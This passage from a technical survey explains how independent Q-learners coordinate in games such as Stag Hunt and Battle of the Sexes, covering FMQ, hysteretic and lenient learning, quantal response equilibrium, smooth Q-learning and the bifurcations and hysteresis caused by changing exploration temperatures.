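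Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, instead changed how agents select actions. Their FMQ heuristic (for Frequency Maximum Q-value) adds a bonus to the ordinary estimate:

E(a) = Q(a) + c × F(a) × Rmax(a)

Rmax(a) is the highest reward that action a has brought so far, F(a) is the share of tries in which it brought that reward, and c sets the size of the bonus. The agent applies the Boltzmann rule to E instead of Q. An action that often brings its best reward gets a large bonus, even if its average is poor. The agents almost always converged to the best joint action, even where miscoordination brought a heavy penalty.

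Hysteretic Q-learning, from Matignon and colleagues, keeps the ordinary estimates but uses two learning rates. The agent updates its estimate at the usual rate α when a reward exceeds it and at a smaller rate β when a reward falls short. In the matrix games, α was 0.1 and β was 0.01, so a reward below the estimate moved it a tenth as far as a reward the same distance above it.

Lenient learners ignore many low rewards at first and fewer later. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, describe a method that they first reported in 2005. Each action has its own temperature, which falls every time the agent plays that action. The agent always updates its estimate of an action's value when the reward is at or above that estimate. When the reward is lower, the agent updates the estimate only with some probability, which rises as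 the action's temperature falls. With their settings, the probability is about 3 percent after 1,100 tries of an action and 75 percent after 1,600. The same temperatures control exploration, so the agent explores less as it becomes less lenient.

We can compare these rules by how they move the switching threshold in Stag Hunt. The figures are long-run averages against a partner that hunts stag at a fixed rate.

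| Learning rule | How often the partner must hunt stag before the agent prefers stag |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 0.6 |
| FMQ, c = 10 | 0.12 |
| Hysteretic, β = α/10 | 0.13 |
| Lenient | about 0.01 at first, rising to 0.6 |
| Optimistic | any rate above zero |

A partner choosing at random hunts stag half the time, which is above all these thresholds except the first and the final value for lenient learners. In the other cases, early exploration therefore teaches learners to hunt stag instead of hare. Exploration can also move a pair to stag after it has settled on hare. A partner that ranks hare first still hunts stag at rate ε/2, so hysteretic learners come to prefer stag once ε exceeds about 0.26. No amount of exploration has that effect on plain learners.

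Matignon and colleagues compared four of the rules over 3,000 runs of 7,500 rounds each. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a best joint action.

| Both agents use | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| FMQ | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Optimistic learning | 95.8% | 50.6% |

Optimistic learners did worse than plain ones in the penalty game because a and c both looked worth 10 to them, so they matched only half the time. Lauer and Riedmiller had an additional rule for such ties, under which an agent changes its choice only when it finds a higher reward than before. The lenient learners of Panait and colleagues reached (a, a) in 99.2 percent of runs in the climbing game, and always reached one of the best outcomes in the penalty game with k = −10. Sullivan and colleagues found that plain learners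 almost always did so at k = −10 too, even though b has the highest average reward against a random partner. Researchers later applied both hysteretic and lenient updates to deep neural networks.

FMQ depended heavily on the exploration schedule. Kapetanakis and Kudenko had used a temperature that fell exponentially towards a floor. *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, later tested FMQ on the climbing game. FMQ reached the best outcome in every run with a suitable schedule of this kind, but in only 23 percent of runs with ε fixed at 0.1.

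Matignon and colleagues traced the failure to how FMQ calculates F(a), the fraction of an action's tries that earned its maximum reward. Suppose an agent has tried action a 200 times before its partner first matches it. The reward of 11 is a new maximum, but the agent has received it in only one of 201 tries, so F(a) is about 0.005 and the bonus is tiny. Heavy early exploration avoids this because the agents soon try every combination of actions. Matignon and colleagues changed the rule so that F(a) returns to 1 whenever an action brings a new maximum, and replaced the count with a running average. With these changes, agents reached the best outcome every time at a constant ε of 0.1.

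### What the remedies assume about the partner

With all four remedies, learners treat a low reward as a sign that their partner was exploring or had not yet learned. This can be wrong when the payoffs themselves are random. In one version of the climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7 but its best reward exceeds the 11 at (a, a). In tests by Matignon and colleagues, optimistic learners reached (a, a) in 7 percent of runs, hysteretic learners in 60 percent and FMQ learners in all of them. When every cell had random rewards, FMQ learners succeeded in only 21 percent of runs. Panait and colleagues found that lenient learners succeeded in 93.5 percent of runs of that game, because they eventually take low rewards into account.

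The remedies also depend on the partner responding. If a hysteretic learner in Stag Hunt has a partner who hunts stag one time in five and never changes, the learner's estimates settle near 2.1 for stag and 1.9 for hare. It therefore keeps hunting stag and earns 0.6 per round, when hare would earn 1.6. Its optimism helps only if the partner starts to hunt stag more often.

Sullivan and colleagues tested the point by pairing different kinds of learner. In the ordinary climbing game, one FMQ learner was enough to bring a plain Q-learner to the best outcome in nearly every run, as Kapetanakis and Kudenko had reported. A lenient learner with a plain partner succeeded in 47 percent of runs, hardly more often than two plain learners did. In the game where only (b, b) has random rewards, the lenient and plain pair succeeded in fewer than one run in a thousand, because the plain learner settled on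 c early and the lenient one eventually had to follow.

When rewards were random in every cell, two plain learners reached the best outcome in 46 percent of runs, but a plain learner paired with an FMQ learner reached it in only 0.3 percent. Two lenient learners reached it in 93 percent. A method's success with a copy of itself therefore poorly predicted its success with a different partner.

In Battle of the Sexes, optimism works against coordination. Agent 1's highest reward comes from a1 and agent 2's from a2, so two optimistic learners that have met at both events each keep choosing their favourite and earn nothing. Hysteretic learners are less extreme, but they still keep choosing their favourite for longer than plain learners do. With β = α/10, agent 2 accepts a1 only if agent 1 plays it more than 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a plain learner. If agent 1 is ε-greedy,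 its ε must therefore stay below about 0.18 for agent 2 to keep accepting a1, compared with 2/3 if agent 2 is a plain learner. Agent 1 accepts a2 only while agent 2's ε is below about 0.32, compared with 0.8 if agent 1 is a plain learner.

### Coordinated exploration and taking turns

Verbeeck, Nowe and colleagues coordinated the agents' exploration with a method called Exploring Selfish Reinforcement Learning (ESRL), which divides a run into phases. In an exploration phase, each agent learns from its own rewards until the pair settles on an outcome. Between phases, each agent may exclude the action it settled on, so that the agents search a smaller game in the next phase. In common-interest games, they can then compare the average rewards from different phases and return to the best outcome.

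In Stag Hunt, this method needs only one exclusion. If the first phase ends at hare, both agents exclude hare, so the second phase can end only at stag. Each agent then compares stag's payoff of 3 with hare's 1.5 and chooses stag. Neither has to estimate stag's value while its partner explores at random, as plain Q-learners had to. But both must exclude hare in the same phase, because an agent that excludes it alone gets 0.

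By 2007 the group had extended the method to games of conflicting interest, where the agent that is ahead temporarily gives up its action so that the other can catch up. In Battle of the Sexes, if the first phase ends with both agents playing a1, which pays agent 1 more, agent 1 excludes a1 and agent 2 learns that only a2 now pays. Agent 2 then gets more, so it later excludes a2 and the pair returns to a1. If the agents spend equal time at each equilibrium, agent 1 averages 1.25 and agent 2 averages 1.5. If they stayed at either one, the worse-off agent would get only 1.

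Ordinary independent learners with decaying exploration cannot learn to take turns in this way, because each ends up repeating one action. Turn-taking requires agents to follow a common timetable and share enough information about their rewards to determine who is ahead. Both agents must also sometimes give up their preferred action. If agent 2 never excludes a2, agent 1 gives way once and the pair then stays at a2.

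## Equations for Q-learning and critical exploration rates, 1995 to 2012

The experiments with falling temperatures gave success rates for particular games and settings, but no way to predict results in other cases. Two separate lines of research led to equations for predicting them. Economists worked out which strategies players settle on when they make mistakes, and researchers on learning algorithms later found that Q-learners using the Boltzmann rule settle on the same ones.

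### Quantal response equilibrium

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaced the best replies of Nash equilibrium with noisy replies, in which players choose better actions more often but no action with certainty. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's choice probabilities are a noisy reply to the other's, so each player takes the other's mistakes into account.

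In the most common version, the noisy reply is the Boltzmann rule applied to expected payoffs. Suppose both agents in Stag Hunt have temperature T and hunt stag with probabilities x and y. The pair is at a QRE when

T ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2.5y − 1.5

T ln(y/(1 − y)) = 2.5x − 1.5

Each right-hand side is the expected payoff of stag minus that of hare. At T = 1 the only solution is x = y = 0.347. Stag's expected payoff is 0.63 lower than hare's against a partner that hunts stag 34.7 percent of the time, and a learner using the Boltzmann rule responds to that difference by also hunting stag 34.7 percent of the time.

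Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, apply the idea to a 1989 experiment in which people played a Battle of the Sexes with randomly chosen strangers. Players got 6 for meeting at their own favourite event and 2 for meeting at the other. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, players give way 25 percent of the time. The QRE at a temperature of 2.5 predicts about 40 percent, and the participants gave way 37 percent of the time. This match is weak evidence by itself, because some temperature would fit any rate between 25 and 50 percent. The same temperature also came close to the cooperation rate in a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, although Goeree, Holt and Palfrey warn that a temperature that fits one experiment may not fit another.

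### The branch from uniform play

When T is very high, both agents play each action about half the time, and the game has only one QRE. As T falls, this QRE moves continuously along a path that economists call the principal branch. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game this branch leads to a single Nash equilibrium as T approaches zero. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extended the result to many other kinds of noisy reply. The software package Gambit can trace the branch numerically.

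In Stag Hunt, the branch ends at hare whatever the exact form of the noise. It starts where both agents hunt stag half the time, and hare has the higher expected payoff there. To reach stag, one agent would first have to hunt stag more than half the time while its partner still hunted stag less than 60 percent of the time. That agent would be playing the worse action more often than the better one, which a noisy reply rules out.

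Battle of the Sexes is harder to analyze because the agents initially favor different actions. Against an opponent who plays each action half the time, agent 1 gains 0.25 on average by choosing a1 over a2, while agent 2 gains 0.5 by choosing a2 over a1. Agent 2's gain is larger, so its choices move further from an even split as T falls.

| Temperature of both agents | Agent 1 plays a1 | Agent 2 plays a1 |
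|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.443 |
| 1.23 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.360 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.041 |

At T = 1.23, agent 2's probability of playing a1 reaches 0.4, agent 1's switching threshold. Below that temperature, agent 1 favours a2 as well, and the branch ends at a2. If the agents' temperatures differ, the branch can end at a1 instead.

In both games the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, developed a method for following the branch through large games and, as an application, derived its link with risk dominance in two-by-two games. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, studied how far the selection depends on the type of noise. They considered every noisy reply that depends only on payoff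 differences, favours no action in advance and is the same for both players, and found conditions under which all such replies select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Both payoff tables meet these conditions, but in some coordination games that do not, the selection may depend on the type of noise.

### From Q-updates to smooth Q-learning

QRE describes resting points but not how players reach them. In 2003 Karl Tuyls, Katja Verbeeck and Tom Lenaerts, and separately Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield, published differential equations that link learning that includes exploration to the equations of evolutionary biology. Kianercy and Galstyan give a short derivation for Q-learning, which takes three steps when there are two actions.

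First, let the learning rate α be small, so that rewards average out before an estimate moves far. Each estimate then changes at the rate α(expected payoff − estimate). If d is agent 1's estimate for stag minus its estimate for hare, subtracting one equation from the other gives

rate of change of d = α [(2.5y − 1.5) − d]

Second, the Boltzmann rule ties the estimates to the choice probabilities, because it implies that d = T ln(x/(1 − x)). Third, a small change in d changes x by x(1 − x)/T times as much. Together these steps give

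rate of change of x = (α/T) x(1 − x) [(2.5y − 1.5) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

Agent 2 follows the same equation with x and y exchanged. This pair of equations is smooth Q-learning for Stag Hunt.

The first term in the square brackets raises x when stag gives a higher reward than hare and lowers x when it gives a lower one. Without the second term, the equation would be the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. The second term pushes x towards one half, where play is uniform, because the logarithm being subtracted is positive when x is above one half and negative when x is below. This push is stronger at higher temperatures and when x is further from one half.

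For example, suppose both agents hunt stag 80 percent of the time. The reward term is 0.5. At T = 0.3, the pull towards uniform play is 0.42, so stag becomes more frequent. At T = 0.4, the pull is 0.55, so stag becomes less frequent even though it pays more than hare.

Strategies stop changing when the two terms cancel, which is the condition for a QRE. They also stay fixed when x is 0 or 1, but those points are unstable at any positive temperature, so learners that start with some chance of each action move away from them.

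Leonardos and Piliouras show that each agent learns as if it received a bonus for variety, equal to T times the entropy of its strategy. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. With two actions it is −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), where x is the probability of choosing the first action. This is 0 for an agent that always plays the same action and 0.69 for one that plays each action half the time. They argue that exploration in this model is a rational search for information rather than mistakes. They also prove that an agent's total regret, measured in payoffs that include the bonus, stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. This result holds in every game and for every equilibrium the agents might reach, so it does not help predict which one they reach.

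A second theorem in the same paper is more useful for that purpose. It covers weighted potential games, in which a single function reflects every agent's gain from changing its action, up to a fixed factor for each agent. Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes both belong to this class. When the entropy bonuses are added to the function, it rises throughout learning until the agents reach a QRE. In Stag Hunt, if both agents hunt stag with probability p, the function is

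2.5p² − 3p + 2T × entropy(p)

We can picture the learners climbing a landscape. At temperature T = 0, it has a peak at each end, with height 0 at hare and −0.5 at stag. The entropy bonus raises the middle, and raises it more at higher temperatures. Because stag's peak is lower, it takes less exploration to turn it into part of the slope up to hare.

### Rarely played actions are rarely updated

The derivation assumes that both estimates adjust equally fast, but in ordinary Q-learning an agent updates only its estimate for the action it plays. An agent that hunts stag 10 percent of the time updates its estimate for hare nine times as often as its estimate for stag.

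Because the agent updates only the estimate for the action it plays, learning can move in the wrong direction for a while. Suppose the agent has T = 0.3, α = 0.1 and estimates of 0.84 for stag and 1.50 for hare, so it hunts stag 10 percent of the time. Its partner now starts hunting stag in every round, which raises the payoff to 3 for stag and 2 for hare. In the next round, the estimate for stag rises by 0.022 on average and the estimate for hare by 0.045. The agent therefore hunts stag less often at first, although stag has become the better reply. In the smooth equations, the estimate for stag would rise more than four times as fast as the estimate for hare.

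Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls examined this mismatch in 2010 and proposed frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which makes the algorithm fit the equations. David Leslie and Edmund Collins had earlier used a similar correction. The adjusted rule is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + min(β/x(a), 1) × α (r − Q(a))

where x(a) is the agent's current probability of playing a, and β is a small constant. With β = 0.05, an action that the agent plays 10 percent of the time gets half the full learning rate, and one that it plays 90 percent of the time gets about an eighteenth. If α = 0.1, both estimates close an average of 0.5 percent of their gap per round. The minimum in the formula stops a single reward from moving a very rare action's estimate too far. As a result, actions that an agent plays less than 5 percent of the time still lag behind. The correction also slows learning, since the agent makes only small changes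 to the estimates it could update most often.

The adjustment keeps the same resting points, because each estimate there already equals its action's expected payoff. But it changes the path to them, so ordinary and adjusted learners with the same initial estimates can end at different resting points.

### Why Boltzmann learners settle down

Kianercy and Galstyan proved that smooth Q-learning converges to a rest point in every two-by-two game whenever both temperatures are positive. They plotted the agents' strategies by their log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)) and ln(y/(1 − y)), and followed a patch of starting points. As learning proceeds, the patch's area shrinks at a constant relative rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. Learning therefore cannot loop forever, because a loop would carry the patch inside it onto itself and leave the area unchanged.

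In Matching Pennies, where one agent wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ, strategies circle forever at zero temperature but spiral inwards at any positive temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that the permanent cycles reported at positive temperatures in an earlier paper were actually slow convergence.

ε-greedy learners are not guaranteed to settle. Wunder and colleagues kept the unequal update speeds in their equations. An agent's behaviour jumps whenever a different action takes the higher estimate, so each combination of the two agents' preferred actions has its own set of equations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet from some initial estimates these learners never settle. They cooperate until exploration makes defection look better to one of them. Both agents' estimates then fall, and eventually the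 pair returns to cooperation. In one run with ε = 0.1, the two agents' payoffs averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, far above the 1 that each would get from mutual defection. Boltzmann learners in Kianercy and Galstyan's version of the game have a single resting point and always reach it.

In Battle of the Sexes, where ε-greedy learners do settle, Wunder and colleagues compared them with agents that gradually shift their probabilities toward higher reward. The two kinds of learner could reach different pure equilibria from the same starting point in the same game, so the learning rule can affect which equilibrium is selected.

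Smooth Q-learning has one, two or three resting points in a two-by-two game. In coordination games, low temperatures give three, one near each Nash equilibrium, and high temperatures leave only one. When there are three, the two near the pure equilibria are stable and the one near the mixed equilibrium is unstable. Kianercy and Galstyan derive a limit on the product of the two agents' temperatures, above which there is only one resting point. The limit is 0.39 in Stag Hunt and 0.47 in Battle of the Sexes. One agent can therefore explore a lot without eliminating the second stable resting point, provided the other explores little enough. Staying within the limit does not guarantee more than one resting point, however, and the actual critical rates are lower in both games.

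Unequal temperatures can also create extra resting points in a game with only one Nash equilibrium. When the temperatures are equal, such a game always has one resting point. In Kianercy and Galstyan's example, one agent has an action that is always better, while the other earns more by coordinating. If the first agent's temperature is very low, it nearly always plays its better action, and there is one resting point. At intermediate temperatures, it mixes its actions enough to produce three resting points, and at high temperatures there is one again.

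### Stag disappears at a temperature of 0.363

If both agents in Stag Hunt have the same temperature T, they hunt stag with the same probability p at every resting point. The resting points therefore solve one equation, 2.5p − 1.5 = T ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Temperature of both agents | Stag played at the hare resting point | At the unstable resting point | At the stag resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
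| 0.2 | 0.06% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.35 | 1.5% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.363 | 1.8% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | none | none |
| 1 | 35% | none | none |

The unstable resting point is the border between the outcomes. Two agents who hunt stag equally often move to the stag resting point if they hunt it more often than at the border, and to hare if they hunt it less often. As the temperature rises, the border moves up from 60 percent stag and the stag resting point moves down from 100 percent. At the critical rate, T = 0.363, the two points meet and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold, leaving only hare. In the landscape picture, a peak sinks to the level of the low point beside it and both vanish. When the temperature falls back below the critical rate, the two points reappear.

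At the critical rate, stag is still clearly the better reply, worth 2.47 against 1.91 for hare when the partner hunts stag 82 percent of the time. The outcome collapses because each agent's exploration feeds back on the other's. If one agent hunts stag one percentage point less often, stag's advantage over hare shrinks by 0.025. At T = 0.3, the other agent responds by hunting stag only about 0.4 points less often, so the disturbance dies out. At the critical rate, the other agent hunts stag a full point less often, which leads the first agent to drop another point, and so on.

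Unlike Boltzmann agents, ε-greedy agents do not explore more as stag's advantage shrinks. An ε-greedy pair can sustain the stag equilibrium until each agent hunts stag only 60 percent of the time, whereas a Boltzmann pair loses it at 82 percent.

Which resting point survives as the temperature rises depends on risk dominance, so it need not be hare. In Kianercy and Galstyan's Stag Hunt, a joint stag hunt pays 6 to each agent, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Hare pays 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise. Stag is risk-dominant because it pays more than hare whenever the partner hunts stag with probability above 0.4, which is less than one half. The hare resting point vanishes at T = 0.726. The stag resting point survives at all higher temperatures, although the agents play stag less reliably as T rises.

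### Why a slow explore-then-exploit schedule follows the branch

Suppose two Stag Hunt learners start at a high temperature that falls very slowly to zero. At first there is only one resting point, and they approach it from any initial estimates. As the temperature falls, the learners follow this point as it moves gradually along the principal branch. The stag resting point appears when the temperature reaches 0.363, but by then the learners hunt stag less than 2 percent of the time. They would need to hunt stag 82 percent of the time to reach it, so they end at hare.

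A slow decay here means one that is slow compared with learning. Learners slightly off the hare resting point close at least a third of the gap by the time each estimate has been updated 1/α times. For α = 0.01 that is 100 updates, so a decay that allows several thousand updates of each estimate keeps the learners close to the branch. This calculation assumes that both estimates adjust equally fast, but ordinary Q-learners can take much longer to revise their estimate of an action they seldom play.

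Agents may not follow the branch if the schedule is fast. Suppose both start with estimates of 3 for stag and 2 for hare. At T = 1 they hunt stag 73 percent of the time, and if the temperature stayed there they would drift down to 35 percent. But if it drops immediately to 0.3, the same estimates make them hunt stag 97 percent of the time, which is above the border of 70 percent, so they settle at stag. A falling temperature makes an agent choose the action it already prefers more often. The equation for x omits this effect because its derivation holds T constant, which is a good approximation only if T changes slowly.

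The gap between the two stable resting points also causes hysteresis. If a temporary rise in temperature pushes learners from stag to hare, they do not return to stag when the temperature falls.

### How Battle of the Sexes splits in two

In a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, agent 1 receives 2 and agent 2 receives 1 if both choose a1, and these payoffs are reversed if both choose a2. When the agents share the same high temperature, the only resting point is symmetric, and each agent plays its own favourite action slightly more than half the time. At T = 0.73 each does so 58 percent of the time. Below that temperature this resting point remains but is unstable, and two stable ones appear, one on either side of it.

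| Temperature of both agents | Near a1: agent 1 and agent 2 play a1 | Near a2: agent 1 and agent 2 play a1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 74% and 58% | 42% and 26% |
| 0.6 | 89% and 75% | 25% and 11% |

This is a pitchfork bifurcation, named after the shape of its graph, in which one line splits into three. The new resting points start at the old one and move away from it, whereas stag's resting point appears far from where the learners are. Learners following a slow schedule therefore arrive at the split. As the exploration rate approaches the critical value, they correct small deviations more and more slowly, and just below that value deviations grow. Chance rewards or a slight difference between the agents then determine which side they take. This game is one of the exceptions to McKelvey and Palfrey's result that the branch selects a single equilibrium.

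The Battle of the Sexes used in earlier sections lacks this symmetry, and its principal branch runs smoothly to a2. The stable resting point near a1 appears separately, through a saddle-node bifurcation at T = 0.514. At that bifurcation, agent 1 plays a1 about 80 percent of the time and agent 2 plays it about 68 percent. Kianercy and Galstyan found that most coordination games have this kind of disconnected pitchfork. The pitchfork is connected only if neither equilibrium is risk-dominant and the agents' payoff differences change equally fast with their partner's behaviour.

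A cusp connects the two cases. It appears when we vary the payoffs as well as the temperature. In Stag Hunt, stag's advantage over hare is 2.5 times the amount by which the partner's probability of hunting stag exceeds the switching threshold. If we change the payoffs so that only the threshold moves, the critical rate changes as follows:

| Switching threshold | Critical temperature | Resting point that vanishes |
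|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.363 | hare |
| 0.45 | 0.455 | hare |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | neither, because the two merge |
| 0.55 | 0.455 | stag |
| 0.6 | 0.363 | stag |
| 0.7 | 0.228 | stag |

These critical temperatures form two curves when plotted against the threshold, one for the loss of hare and one for the loss of stag. The curves meet at a cusp where the threshold is 0.5. If the temperature falls while the threshold is exactly 0.5, the learners pass through the cusp and the branch splits in a pitchfork bifurcation. At any other threshold, the branch runs smoothly to one equilibrium, and the other equilibrium appears through a saddle-node bifurcation. The critical temperature is most sensitive to payoffs near the cusp. It falls by 0.17 as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but by only 0.09 from 0.55 to 0.6.

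Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, proved that when two players have two actions each, folds and cusps are the only types of sudden change that can occur in QRE of this kind as the temperatures vary. Other two-by-two games can combine folds and cusps in more complicated ways.

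## Stag Hunt: how a temporary rise in exploration changes the outcome for good, 2010 to 2022

When a parameter change removes a stable resting point at a fold, reversing the change does not return the system to that point. This is called hysteresis, and it means that the final state depends on the parameter's path as well as its final value. Iron, for example, can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed.

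### Taxes and effort costs

Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, studied how quantal response equilibria change when a government taxes the players. Under the Boltzmann rule, a tax that takes half of every payoff has the same effect on choices as doubling the temperature. Two stag hunters with a temperature of 0.2 would behave as if it were 0.4. This is above the critical value of 0.363, so they would switch to hare and keep hunting it even after the tax was abolished.

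Wolpert and colleagues were more interested in using the effect to improve outcomes. In games based on Battle of the Sexes, they found ways to raise taxes gradually and then remove them that left both players better off than at the start. Both players gained at every step along some of these paths. When one player lost at first, they suggested compensating that player with a bond that both would repay later. They also warned that a small disturbance can make players near a fold "fall off the edge", so a society might benefit from staying away from folds even if that lowers its payoff. These results assume that players move to the nearest equilibrium after each small change, which the paper does not derive from a learning rule.

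Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested for hysteresis in 128 people, who played in fixed groups of four for 60 rounds. In each round, every player chose a high effort of 6 or a low effort of 1.5, and earned the lowest effort in the group minus a cost c per unit of their own effort. At c = 0.5, each player earned $3 if all four chose high effort. Low effort always earned $0.75, and high effort lost $1.50 if anyone else chose low. The game is a Stag Hunt in which the hunt succeeds only if all four hunters take part.

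In half the groups, the cost c rose gradually from −0.05 to 1.05 and then fell back. In the other half, it started at 1.05, fell gradually to −0.05 and then rose back. At either extreme, one choice is better whatever the others do. The table shows the share of rounds at c = 0.5 in which the whole group chose high effort.

| Path of the cost | First time at 0.5 | Second time at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
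| Low, high, low | 85% | 56% |
| High, low, high | 13% | 69% |

The gap between 85 and 13 percent is good evidence of hysteresis, because the two sets of groups played the same game at about the same stage of the session and differed only in the costs they had faced before. The rise from 13 to 69 percent suggests that a temporary fall in cost can still help a group after the cost rises again, although these groups also had more experience the second time. Romero cites earlier experiments with similar results. In one, Brandts and Cooper paid temporary bonuses for coordination, and effort stayed higher after the bonuses ended than it had been before.

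A temporary rise in cost did less harm to coordination than the theory predicts, since more than half the groups coordinated on high effort when the cost returned to 0.5. Many participants had kept choosing high effort throughout. At a cost of 0.99, 66 percent chose it, risking a loss of $4.44 for the chance of earning 6 cents instead of 2.

### Raising the temperature on purpose

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, proposed temporarily raising the temperature to move agents from a worse equilibrium to a better one. Someone who controls the temperatures raises one agent's until the worse equilibrium disappears, waits for both agents to move, and then lowers both temperatures to zero. The advantage is that the agents then stay at the better equilibrium without further intervention, whereas a subsidy that holds agents at a good outcome may have to continue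 forever. The paper suggested taxation and cancer treatment as possible applications, with types of tumour cell in place of agents in the latter.

They proved that this works in every two-by-two coordination game where one pure equilibrium gives the highest total payoff, except when neither agent loses more by deviating alone from that equilibrium than from the other. Stag Hunt falls under this exception, because an agent who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 1.5 at the hare equilibrium. As the temperature falls from a high level, the principal branch always leads to hare.

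In Stag Hunt, we can also rule out fast changes in temperature. An agent that ranks hare first hunts stag less than half the time at any temperature, so two such agents keep reinforcing each other's preference for hare, however their temperatures change. Without lucky rewards, no exploration schedule can move a pair of plain Q-learners from hare to stag.

A temporary change in payoffs can permanently move hunters from hare to stag. Suppose two hunters with a temperature of 0.2 have settled on hare, and a sponsor offers 2 to any hunter who goes after stag alone. Stag now has the higher payoff whatever the partner does, so both hunters eventually switch. Once both hunt stag, the sponsor pays out almost nothing and can withdraw the offer without losing the stag equilibrium.

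Romero's costs and this bonus move the switching threshold, which can make either equilibrium disappear. A rise in temperature does not move the threshold, and in Stag Hunt it can remove only the stag equilibrium.

### The gap between stag and hare

Leonardos and Piliouras studied where the resting points of smooth Q-learning can lie when the two agents have any positive temperatures, equal or not. Their Theorem 4.2 has two cases for two-by-two coordination games, and the one that applies to Stag Hunt requires both switching thresholds to be above one half.

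Let x and y be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 play the first action, and let x_mix and y_mix be those probabilities at the mixed equilibrium. Each of these is also the switching threshold of the other agent. If both are above 1/2, the theorem states that every quantal response equilibrium satisfies one of two conditions:

- x > x_mix and y > y_mix, or
- x < 1/2 and y < 1/2.

In Stag Hunt both thresholds are 0.6. At any resting point, whatever the agents' temperatures, either both hunt stag more than 60 percent of the time or both hunt it less than half the time.

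The proof uses the fact that, at a resting point, a Boltzmann learner plays an action more than half the time only if that action has the higher average payoff. If agent 1 hunts stag more than half the time, stag must have the higher average payoff for agent 1, so agent 2 must hunt stag more than 60 percent of the time. Since that is also more than half, the same reasoning shows that agent 1 must hunt stag more than 60 percent of the time. If agent 1 instead hunts stag less than half the time, hare has the higher average payoff for agent 2, so agent 2 also hunts stag less than half the time.

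The resting points form a surface above a plane whose axes are the two temperatures. The height of the surface is agent 1's probability of hunting stag. In Stag Hunt the surface has two separate pieces. The lower piece lies below a height of 0.5 and covers the whole plane, because every pair of temperatures has a resting point between hare and an even split. The upper piece lies above 0.6 and covers only the corner where exploration is low. It has a top layer of stable stag resting points and a bottom layer of unstable ones, and the two layers meet at the fold.

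The two pieces are not connected, so a pair on the upper piece jumps to the lower one when it reaches the fold. On the lower piece, both agents hunt stag less than half the time, which is below the threshold of 0.6. Hare is then the better reply for each of them, so they move to hare if they stop exploring. The same reasoning holds with stag and hare swapped when both thresholds are below one half.

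Leonardos and Piliouras describe this as the case where the agents' interests are aligned, meaning that both prefer the same equilibrium. That is true of their examples, but the theorem's condition concerns thresholds, and agents can prefer the same equilibrium without meeting it. Suppose both agents get 3 at the first equilibrium and 2 at the second. If they fail to match, agent 1 gets 2.5 for playing the second action and 0 for playing the first, while agent 2 gets 0 either way. Both prefer the first equilibrium, but agent 1's threshold is 0.8 and agent 2's is 0.4, so this game does not have the gap.

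### One cycle of exploration, from stag to hare

Suppose two agents have settled on stag and both follow a one-cycle schedule that peaks at a temperature of 1. If the temperature changes slowly enough, they stay close to a resting point except when they jump from one to another. When the temperature has risen to 0.3, they still hunt stag 95 percent of the time. At 0.363, the stag resting point disappears, and the agents jump to one where they hunt stag less than 2 percent of the time.

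After the jump, more exploration makes the agents hunt stag more often again, up to 35 percent of the time at the peak. They do so only because they are choosing more randomly, and both still rank hare first. By the time the temperature has fallen back to 0.3, they hunt stag less than 1 percent of the time.

Leonardos and Piliouras simulated this case, with both agents starting near stag and following one-cycle schedules. The agents switched permanently to hare. The researchers also tried every combination of one-cycle and explore-then-exploit schedules for the two agents, from a range of starting points, and every run ended at hare.

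An explore-then-exploit schedule that starts above the critical rate ends at the same equilibrium as the one-cycle schedule, because it starts at the point the one-cycle schedule reaches halfway through. The starting level of exploration matters more than the shape of the schedule. Two agents that begin at stag and lower their temperatures from 0.3 to zero never reach the fold, so they end at stag.

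These simulations illustrate the theorem but do not test how well it describes ordinary Q-learners. In each run, the agents changed their choice probabilities 20,000 times and updated their estimates 1,000 times between changes. Leonardos and Piliouras also replaced the random sequence of actions and rewards with its average, so chance played no part and even rarely played actions received regular updates.

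### How much exploration breaks up a stag pair

The critical rate of 0.363 applies when both agents explore equally. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that enough exploration by one agent also leads to the hare equilibrium, and we can calculate how much is enough from the payoffs.

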